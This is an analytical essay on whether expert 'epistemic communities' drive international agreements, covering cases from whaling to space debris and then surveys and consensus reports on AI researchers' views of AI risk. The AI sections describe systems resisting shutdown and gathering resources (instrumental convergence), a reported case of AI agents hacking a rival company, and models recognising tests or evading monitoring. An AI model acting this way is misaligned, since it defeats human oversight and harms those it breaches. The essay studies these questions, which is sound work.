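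Other political scientists give the experts even less credit. They argue that American politicians wanted to solve domestic problems and shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that the United States used its power in financial markets to rule out the status quo. If they are right, the accord brought no joint gain. A list of technical standards would not reveal this, because the Basel Accord would look much like a standard that experts had persuaded everyone to adopt.

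### Whaling and commodity agreements

In whaling, international agreements became stricter while experts lost influence. The International Whaling Commission had presided over the depletion of large whales for decades. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes how the commission gradually became more conservation-minded, partly because it was getting better scientific advice. In 1974 the commission adopted stricter procedures that tied catches to estimates of each whale stock, and in 1982 it adopted a moratorium on all commercial whaling.

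Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, argues that governments' choices can be understood only by considering the three groups that competed to influence them, namely industry managers, cetologists and environmentalists. The 1974 rules clearly reflect the cetologists' approach, since they set catches stock by stock, which required estimates of each stock. The later blanket moratorium needed no such estimates. According to *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission*, the environmental movement had by then "hijacked" the commission, whose members became polarised and paid little regard to scientific advice.

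Peterson regards US government pressure on other states to comply as central to the outcomes in 1974 and 1982. If a study recorded only whether states had agreed, the moratorium would count as the greatest success, although it was closer to a defeat for the cetologists.

Talks on commodity agreements failed in a different way, collapsing once experts saw no joint gain in the agreements. In the 1970s, developing countries wanted international schemes to steady the prices of raw materials they exported, such as tin and cocoa. Haas took the case from a 1984 article by Robert Rothstein.

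The collapse partly supports the theory, because states did roughly what the experts' beliefs implied. But a forecaster who knew only that the experts agreed would probably have predicted cooperation. Economic interests could also explain what happened, since rich importing countries had little wish to pay more for tin and a consensus that the scheme was pointless would have suited them well.

### Health technology assessment: why a united group was not enough

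Health technology assessment (HTA) means weighing the medical, economic, ethical and other evidence about a drug, device or procedure, often to decide whether public money should pay for it. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, dates it to the 1970s, when CT scanners, which were exciting and expensive, spread quickly through hospitals. Health economists, statisticians and some doctors began meeting and founded journals and societies. They eventually shared all four things that Haas requires of an epistemic community. They valued spending public money only on treatments that work or are cost-effective, and believed that decisions based on evidence distribute resources better. They had methods for measuring a treatment's worth, and they wanted governments to adopt HTA.

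From the late 1980s, public agencies for health technology assessment (HTA) spread to most of Western Europe, but not most of Central and Eastern Europe. In *Halted Diffusion*, Löblová (2016) tried to explain why, using documents and 77 interviews with people involved in health policy. She found no satisfactory explanation in countries' resources, how centralised their health systems were, whether insurance contributions or taxes funded them, or the influence of international bodies. She then compared Poland, which established an agency in 2005, with the Czech Republic, which debated one between 2011 and 2013 but didn't establish it.

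The Polish experts' campaign took about three years and followed the theory almost exactly. A community had formed by about 2002. Its members ran workshops and training for officials, and some of them gained influence inside the health ministry. They persuaded the minister that health technology assessment (HTA) would help with two urgent problems: complying with an EU directive on medicine pricing and defining the basic package of publicly covered services.

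The Czech experts also shared beliefs, built up their expertise and promoted it. Löblová found that they had some influence, but the government did not want their advice. She concludes that policymakers' demand for expert input is the main condition for a community's success, and that earlier scholars were wrong to assume that officials facing a complex and uncertain problem will necessarily follow the experts. While Czech policymakers saw no need for expertise, the interests of the other participants in the debate, including the experts who hoped to run the new agency, were "close to irrelevant".

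To show that demand explains a decision, a researcher needs evidence of it from before the decision, because a minister's taking advice doesn't prove that she wanted it. Poland's trouble with the EU directive is weak evidence of demand, since the Czech Republic joined the EU on the same day in 2004 and was subject to the same directive. The legal obligation can't explain the difference between the two countries, so whatever mattered must lie in how ministers saw their problems. Löblová suspects that governments listened to HTA experts more because they wanted to modernise than because of HTA's results, which few people had properly evaluated.

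A researcher studying health technology assessment (HTA) in the EU would have recorded a failure of cooperation in 2018 but would record a success today. European HTA networks date from the late 1980s, yet for decades they had precarious funding and produced no common system. Writing in 2018, Löblová offered several possible reasons: the experts may never have won over important member states, rivals may have opposed them, the issue may have been too close to national control of medicine prices, or officials in Brussels may not have felt any need for the advice. She left the choice between these to further research. The EU then adopted an HTA regulation in 2021, over thirty years after the networks began.

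### Space debris

In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that collisions between satellites would create fragments that would cause more collisions. Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, traces the warning's path through the United Nations. Luboš Perek, a Czechoslovak astronomer who directed the UN's space office, used it in an internal study in 1979. International associations of space scientists, engineers and lawyers then kept attention on the problem with further studies and counts of the objects in orbit, which rose from about 4,500 in 1980 to more than 7,100 in 1987. Only about 5% of the objects in the 1987 count were working satellites.

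Diplomats were slow to act on space debris. The scientific subcommittee of the UN's space committee made it a permanent topic in 1994, 16 years after the first warning. In 2007 the General Assembly endorsed legally non-binding guidelines for limiting new debris.

The experts had also wanted states to remove debris already in orbit. But in 2002 the subcommittee gave the drafting to a committee of national space agencies, which left removal out because it expected government delegations to object. Removal would have been expensive and might have interfered with military operations. Machoň's source for these motives is Perek, who had taken part in the dispute. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, which increased the amount of debris by about a quarter. The experts then tried to bring such weapons into the discussion, but they met the same resistance, and the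 UN committee treated the matter as one for the Conference on Disarmament.

Machoň thinks that debris would probably never have reached the UN's agenda without the scientists. That seems right, because few other people were counting fragments in 1979. He admits that documents alone can't prove that the experts caused the guidelines. His test for identifying an epistemic community is also rather easy, and most professional bodies would pass it. He borrows Cross's signs of cohesion, and counts a shared name, acronym and logo as evidence of a common culture. All four organisations he examined passed, although one fell partly short on how it selects members.

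### Studying successes

None of the seven case studies published with Haas's introduction in 1992 was about experts who agreed while governments did nothing. Five were about epistemic communities and two about similar groups. Six dealt with arrangements that already existed when the volume came out, and the seventh with trade in services, on which states signed an agreement in 1994. Löblová finds the same "success bias" in writing about health technology assessment (HTA) agencies, and thinks researchers came to see the spread of such policies as almost automatic because they ignored the countries that never adopted them.

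Studying only the fields where states reached agreement can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that 32 of 40 technical fields have united expert communities. States reach agreement in 8 of those 32 fields, and in 2 of the 8 fields without a community. The rate is 25% either way, so the experts make no difference. But a researcher who studies only the ten agreements will find a united community in eight of those fields, and may well conclude that experts are the key to cooperation.

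Haas's method of finding members, by looking for names that recur on delegation lists, adds to the bias. Names recur when governments invite the same people back, so a community that governments ignored would be hard to find. Haas recognized some of the difficulty. He cited studies of pesticides in which Britain and the United States, or Canada and the United States, reacted differently to the same evidence from specialists, and said that such examples left it unclear how well expert consensus predicts what states do.

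Larger samples could help, but the tests so far have mostly examined rival explanations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe a test by Ian Rowlands, who used vulnerability and cost to predict which of three kinds of response 24 countries would make to proposals for limiting climate change. He was right about 11 of them. Random guessing would get eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven, so this is weak support for explanations based on interests. A smaller study by Yasuko Kawashima, based on interviews about five industrialised countries, found that vulnerability and cost mattered, but so did political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan who pushed for emissions cuts regardless of either.

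Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004) examined why countries ratify environmental treaties. They combined theories about international institutions with theories about a country's place in the world economy, because they argued that each explains a different link in the same causal chain. They did not design their model around expert communities. In *Learning to Learn*, Haas and Haas gave a scheme for coding the features of international organisations that help turn a shared vision into action, which is closer to what is needed.

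Haas has also written that comparative studies of regimes found that causal ideas and epistemic communities played a powerful role in several fields. But these studies start with regimes, which exist only where states have already agreed to something. A fair test would include fields where talks failed or never started, and would measure what each country's experts believed before any talks began.

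### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the experts agreed on | What states did | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean pollution | Pollution needed broad, joint control | Agreed a plan in the mid-1970s, then tightened it | Visible pollution; the plan itself gave the experts influence |
| Ozone layer | CFCs destroy ozone | Limited CFCs in 1987 and agreed to ban them in 1990 | Low costs and DuPont's substitutes |
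| Nuclear arms control | Missile defences make war more likely | Signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 | Both sides wanted to avoid the expense |
| Bank capital | A bank run could spread worldwide, but at first no shared remedy | Adopted a common standard in 1988 | American and British power |
| Whaling | Catches should depend on whale stocks | Restricted catches in 1974, banned commercial whaling in 1982 | American enforcement and environmentalist pressure |
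| Commodity prices | Cooperation would bring no joint gain | Abandoned coordination | Importers did not want to pay |
| HTA agencies | Evidence should guide health spending | Poland set up an agency; the Czech Republic did not | Ministers' wish to modernise |
| Space debris | States should prevent new debris and remove old debris | Adopted voluntary guidelines on new debris only | Space agencies' own interest in safe orbits |

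The United States backed the winning side on missile defences, ozone, bank capital and whaling. Its support seems to have mattered at least as much as unity among the experts. The arms controllers were not fully united, and unity did little to help the Czech health economists. Experts sometimes won American support by persuasion, as they did with CFCs, but that support can also produce agreement without them, as it did with the central bankers' standard on bank capital.

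Successful expert communities also tended to have members or allies in office. Benedick negotiated for the State Department, Perek ran the UN's space office, and the Polish health economists had colleagues in the ministry. This access put subjects on the agenda more reliably than it persuaded governments to pay for solutions. Governments accepted advice about new space debris but resisted paying to remove existing debris, and they delayed a European system for health technology assessment (HTA) while it threatened their control over medicine prices.

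Expert beliefs predicted the content of agreements better than they predicted whether states would reach one. Someone reading the strategists in 1965 could have guessed that an arms treaty would limit defences as well as missiles, and the cetologists' work offered similar clues to the form of the 1974 whaling rules. But guessing when states would agree, or whether they would agree at all, also required knowing what the US government wanted.

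## Do AI researchers agree about what makes AI dangerous?

Most AI researchers accept that AI could do serious harm, and most want more work on preventing it. They disagree about which harms to expect, how they would come about and what governments should do. As a whole, AI researchers don't meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community, though a smaller group working on AI safety comes much closer.

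### Three camps

One camp worries about losing control of AI. Its members think a developer could build a very capable system whose goals differ from what the developer intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and harder to achieve once the system is switched off, so a capable enough system would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goal. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Evan Hubinger, who works on such problems at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

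Another camp worries about harm to society that has already begun, such as disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs. None of these harms requires a machine with goals of its own. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), some sceptics argue that talk of doomsday distracts from these harms and could lead to rules that favour the biggest companies.

The engineering camp sees AI as fallible software that people trust too much. One expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gave the example of letting a neural network control a vehicle directly. Field uses a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that helps explain why this camp and the loss-of-control camp misunderstand each other. Engineers start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take what Steinhardt calls the philosophy approach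 reason about the limits of very advanced systems, and will consider thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems.

The camps can interpret the same event differently. In the summer of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, 700 AI agents inside the developer OpenAI hacked into a rival company to solve a problem. Someone worried about loss of control would probably see a system breaking rules to reach its goal. An engineer might see poor containment, and a critic of the industry might see a company that faces too few consequences. All three could agree that the incident should never have happened but still want different tests to prevent another.

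Nearly all AI researchers across the different camps rank deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using AI to write malware, near the top of their list of dangers.

### Who answered the surveys

Most of the evidence on what researchers believe comes from five recent surveys. The research project AI Impacts runs the longest series, and has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its fourth round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, describes that round's methods and results. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) polled a larger group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and let them name their worries in their own words. Field's survey was much smaller, but asked about the beliefs behind people's estimates.

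The other two are expert panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that makes forecasts about AI every few months, and published the panel's forecasts of catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

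| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (from Portfolio) | 1,580 authors from six leading AI venues | 10% | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI articles | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 11%, misuse 10%, existential risk 3% |
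| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts, mostly academics | 10% | Agreement with nine statements about AI | 43% agree that catastrophic risks are overstated |
| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries | 20% of the invitations they could track | Chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks within five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
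| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Standing panel of AI experts | Not applicable | Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The surveys' response rates are low enough to limit what they show about AI researchers in general. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses. About 760 people (51% of the 1,489 who answered the relevant questions) put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, which is less than 4% of the addresses. The claim that half of AI researchers believe this assumes that those who didn't respond hold similar views to those who did. In the previous round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but within each group, worried people could still have been more likely to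 respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from only about 4% of the people they invited.

The samples are also skewed in known ways. AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading developers, which publish less than they used to. Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves and asked them to rate only risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually worried. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the study.

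### Do they share values?

Most researchers agree on general statements about AI risk and responsibility. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. AI Impacts found that 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for those systems' effects on the world.

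Agreeing with statements like these requires no sacrifice, and respondents' answers diverge when a question involves one. AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower paces each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. Field's results also suggest that "concerned" means something fairly mild to many people. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

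AI researchers share the value that serious harm from AI is worth preventing. But nearly everyone else shares it too, so it doesn't distinguish them as a community. Haas wanted shared values to give members a reason to act, and researchers differ greatly in how they weigh preventing harm against other considerations, such as the benefits of faster progress.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI researchers call the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe "p(doom)". According to Field, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks it is effectively zero. Part of the gap may exist because people define the catastrophe differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over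 society.

Most researchers fall between Yampolskiy and LeCun, but their views vary widely. In the AI Impacts survey, 49% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment below 10%, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median on the main question was 5% in 2023 and 10% a year later. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in the loss-of-control camp, described this median to TVW as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" if people keep building it. But the question also included futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

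The same survey gives a good reason not to take any of its figures too literally. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the year when every occupation could be automated. The two events sound nearly identical, and it isn't clear why the answers are 56 years apart.

Experts probably disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Two experts who agree about how AI could kill people might therefore give very different estimates because one expects faster progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half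 of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts across all subjects, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others said the evidence was very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

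People can agree about what causes a problem while disagreeing about how likely it is, so none of this shows that researchers lack shared causal beliefs. In the earlier game between states A and B, the likelihood affects L, the expected loss from lax testing, and therefore how much testing is worth doing, but it doesn't determine what to test.

### How would it happen?

The disagreement over mechanisms is stronger evidence against a single community. Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two groups. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Respondents who expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Asked to rate the statement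 that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic risks may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Those who were less familiar with it were more likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

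Field's own experiment counts against the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. Respondents read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their views hardly changed, whichever passage they had read. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings would probably have had some visible effect, though a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

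Saeri and colleagues' panel shows how agreement about severity can hide disagreement about causes. The panel gave "dangerous capabilities" the highest chance of catastrophic harm, 21.5% over five years if governments and companies take no new measures. (Catastrophic here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.) But this category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so experts who worry about different causes could give it the same high score. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, no more than 27% chose any one risk. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks, then the centralisation of power, then disinformation.

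Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also ranked loss of control fairly low among their concerns about the next thirty years. Asked about a list of scenarios, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and about 70% about dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, which is the scenario at the centre of the loss-of-control camp's argument.

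O'Donovan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their open-ended question. They report that only 3% of researchers gave existential risk as their main worry, and say that most see AI as "normal technology". But the 3% depends on how they sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk (3.4%) gives at most 10.4%, since one answer could count towards several categories. That would be about the same share as malicious use, the largest single category. The social harms were also split, between misinformation, jobs, bias and others, so researchers who worry mainly about loss of control would still be a small minority, though a larger one than 3%.

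The results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that people who regard artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across most tasks) as inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%).

So AI researchers as a whole fail Haas's test for shared causal beliefs, though the loss-of-control camp might pass it on its own. The wider field does share a shortlist of dangers, which often includes cyberattacks, weapons and false information. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what would probably cause the first AI event to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, which would fit the engineering camp's view as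 well as any other.

### Do they agree on what counts as evidence?

Critics also dispute the surveys themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He objected that many of its questions assumed the perspective of people who expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint and add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain they are.

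AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* on its methods that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways in 2023 and got similar answers, with medians of 5% on three and 10% on the other. This answers the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but not Dietterich's objection, because all four versions mentioned something like extinction. An open question has the opposite weakness, since it records what comes to mind first and would miss a risk that people consider grave but remote. Both teams also started with a view. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, as its critics point out, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe such risks as speculative.

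This reflects a deeper disagreement about whether anyone can learn about future AI by reasoning ahead of the evidence. After reading a passage that extrapolated recent trends, one of Field's respondents objected that anybody with a scientific brain knows you can't do that. A researcher who thinks instrumental convergence is a sound argument would reply that by the time there is an example, it could be too late. In Haas's account, shared notions of validity help a community settle its internal disputes, but here researchers disagree about which kinds of argument should be considered at all.

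AI researchers share a notion of validity, at least in principle, for claims about what models do now, but not for claims about what they will do in ten years. Engineers and people worried about loss of control can both check whether a model breaks into a test network, and they can follow the same rules for repeating the test and reporting the results.

### Do they want the same policy?

Saeri and colleagues' panel agreed most clearly about who should act. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI, and governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with them. On many of these ratings, at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale.

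Researchers agree much less about what to do. They disagree about the pace of development and about whether developers should let anyone download their most advanced models. Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey wanted such models to be open source, although the question didn't define "open source". People concerned about misuse or loss of control often see releasing models this way as dangerous, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model once it is public.

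The October 2026 letter calling for international oversight of AI systems with advanced hacking abilities shows that people can agree on a policy without necessarily agreeing on the reasons for it. A signatory might fear that criminals will steal such a system, that it will escape by itself, or that careless engineers will connect it to the wrong network. The letter didn't need to specify which of these dangers justified oversight, and it probably got more signatures as a result.

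The letter also doesn't show what AI researchers in general want. O'Donovan and colleagues found more than 165,000 people who had contributed to AI articles in about four years. The letter's 400 or so signatories are roughly 0.25% of that number, and the letter gives no information about those who didn't sign or were never asked.

LeCun sees almost the opposite danger from the one the letter suggests. He considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, and has said that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will mediate the information people receive. TVW reports this as part of the general debate over regulation, not as a reply to the letter. If central control is the main threat, a powerful international overseer could easily seem to add to it. LeCun isn't alone in this worry, since the centralisation of power was the second most common choice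 among Saeri and colleagues' experts. A standard that required expensive tests might reassure the signatories while confirming LeCun's fear that only a few large companies will control AI.

AI researchers as a whole don't share a policy enterprise. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

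### What the consensus reports agree on

Researchers answer the surveys individually, but they write international reports together to record what they can agree on. What these reports contain therefore depends heavily on how the writing was organised.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition in a series that world leaders commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, and more than 30 people wrote this edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to a panel that gave technical feedback on the draft, and the writers decided which feedback to use. The published list of nominating countries and organisations includes China but not the United States. AISI supplied much of the secretariat.

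The Safety Report treats several findings as settled. AI systems are improving quickly but unevenly, criminals use them for fraud and other abuse, and attackers use them in real cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release has also become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The report leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, and how common and severe many of the documented harms are. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because they may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait.

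The list of contributors is one way a report like this can overstate consensus. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. The contributors include Dietterich, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology. Their presence is decent evidence that no single camp ran the project, but it doesn't show which sentences they accept. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first version, was more direct, stating that its contributors continued to disagree on questions "minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies.

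The other way is through scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left out much of what the social-harms camp cares about. Agreement is easier when some of the disputed dangers are left out. The 2026 edition says it is meant to complement bodies with a wider remit, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which issued its first report in July 2026. Governments have a more direct say over who sits on the UN panel, because the General Assembly appoints its 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends.

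The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May 2026. Its 14-member steering committee included academics, officials, leading Chinese scientists and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

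The Singapore Consensus reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". These include harder tests of hacking ability, studies of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and clear limits on abilities that could undermine human control. But the priorities span seven policy areas, from child abuse images and mental health to loss of control, so everyone can find their own concern among them. It is easy to agree on a list when adding one item doesn't mean removing another, and the executive summary reports no vote and doesn't rank the seven areas. People who consider AI safety research a distraction would also have had little reason to attend.

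Many of the same people worked on both documents, so neither independently confirms the other. Bengio chaired the Safety Report and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray and Kwan Yee Ng contributed to both. They also co-wrote Saeri and colleagues' study, and many of that study's co-authors served on its panel. The recurring names, which Haas advised researchers to look for, point to a group that is much smaller than the profession and shares an interest in advanced AI's risks and in testing for them. This group is the best candidate for an epistemic community in the field, though the same names would also recur if organisers kept inviting the same people.

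### Measuring and fearing

Researchers seem to agree more about how to measure AI than about what to fear from it. Contributors to both documents say that test results are becoming less trustworthy because models can recognise when they are being tested, and the Singapore contributors want tests that still work when this happens. People from rival companies and rival states endorsed these points, but the same group would probably not agree on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

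The comparison is rough because no survey has asked the same people about both AI's dangers and how to measure them. The surveys drew on the whole field, whereas most people who write about measurement chose to work on it. Some of the agreement is also about goals that nobody can meet yet. Researchers can all want a test that a model won't recognise, even if none of them knows how to build one, and they may disagree about a lot once rival designs exist.

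What testers measure also depends on which harms they worry about. A tester worried about terrorists will measure how much a model helps a novice trying to make a weapon. Someone worried about loss of control will check whether the model hides its abilities or evades monitoring, and someone worried about social harms may test how it treats job applicants. All three can specify their tests in advance and report the margin of error, but still spend their budgets on different things. This may be why Network members had not settled by February 2026 whether evaluations need a risk model.

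Hacking tests are an exception, because the ability to break into computers is useful to a criminal and could also help a misaligned system escape. If shared beliefs help states to agree, agreement should come sooner on tests like these, which address several fears, than on tests for deception, which mainly matter to one camp. Agreement should also come sooner on how to report a score than on which score should stop a release, because setting that threshold requires a belief about what the model would go on to do.

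## How did the AI safety research community form and cross borders?

The AI safety research community began in the early 2000s among a few philosophers and people who wrote about AI online. Donors who feared that AI could end civilisation paid for much of its growth. In 2023, governments began hiring its members to test AI. The community spread easily between San Francisco and London, but its ties with China depend on a few people, and it barely reaches Africa or Latin America.

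### From a fringe interest to a field

Much of the early thinking about AI safety came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Many prominent researchers say his essays on AI or his Harry Potter fan fiction drew them into the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that causes a catastrophe by trying to make as many paperclips as possible. Stuart Russell, an established computer scientist, opened a research centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that most academics considered this work "very fringe" until quite recently.

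*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University, examines how the community works. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they began in 2022 by looking at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four activities through which members meet and produce knowledge, which Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists as online community-building, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

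Members of the AI safety research community criticise each other's ideas on forums such as LessWrong, much faster than they could through journals. Career advisers steer newcomers towards jobs in the field. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on advances in AI, which gives members common numbers to argue about. Researchers publish papers, often without peer review. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the organisers choose, so a donor can direct research without employing anyone.

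Recruits tend to resemble each other. Ahmed found that many had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Most of the donors have strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the main funder of Transformer. By Transformer's count, it gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Transformer also reports that a typical safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has friends, former colleagues and perhaps a partner at the leading developers.

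Ahmed and her colleagues call this group an epistemic community, but their definition is looser than Haas's. It requires clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and their study is good evidence of both. It is weaker evidence that members agree on the causes of harm or want the same policy. Because the study starts from one donor's grants, it could also make the group look more united than it is, since people who want money from the same fund have a reason to describe their work in similar terms. The study would probably also have missed a Chinese engineer who worked on the same problems with state money.

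The community carried on after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved, which suggests that its members had ties beyond a shared donor.

### Belfield's larger community

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) had already applied Haas's concept to a much larger group, which included researchers, engineers, students and campaigners who worked on AI or its effects, mainly at companies and universities in the United States and Europe.

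Belfield traces the group's political activity back to 2013, when campaigners began working to ban autonomous weapons. A January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, signed by over 8,000 people, calling for safe and beneficial AI. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed another letter, from July of that year, to express concern about autonomous weapons. In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced a set of AI principles, and over a dozen other groups followed with their own.

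A smaller episode is better evidence of a community that can act across borders. In April 2018, 50 people pledged to stop collaborating with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because they thought one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. Signing a letter takes little effort, but this one committed its signatories to giving up joint research, and a foreign institution responded.

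Belfield argued that AI researchers met most of Cross's conditions for influence. Their subject was new and politically prominent, they had access to senior decision makers, and they had got involved while the terms of the debate were still open. He expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as those terms became fixed. He also wrote that they had a strong set of shared causal beliefs, but nearly all his evidence shows them acting together, which people can do for different reasons. The later surveys of AI researchers suggest he was wrong about this for the profession as a whole. His paper is more convincing as an account of how AI researchers got governments to listen.

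Safety researchers were meeting, signing letters and publishing research agendas for years before any government opened an AI institute. This timing reduces the concern about reverse causation, because the institutes can't have created the community's original views. Governments could still have hired the members whose views suited them.

### How large is the community, and how closely connected?

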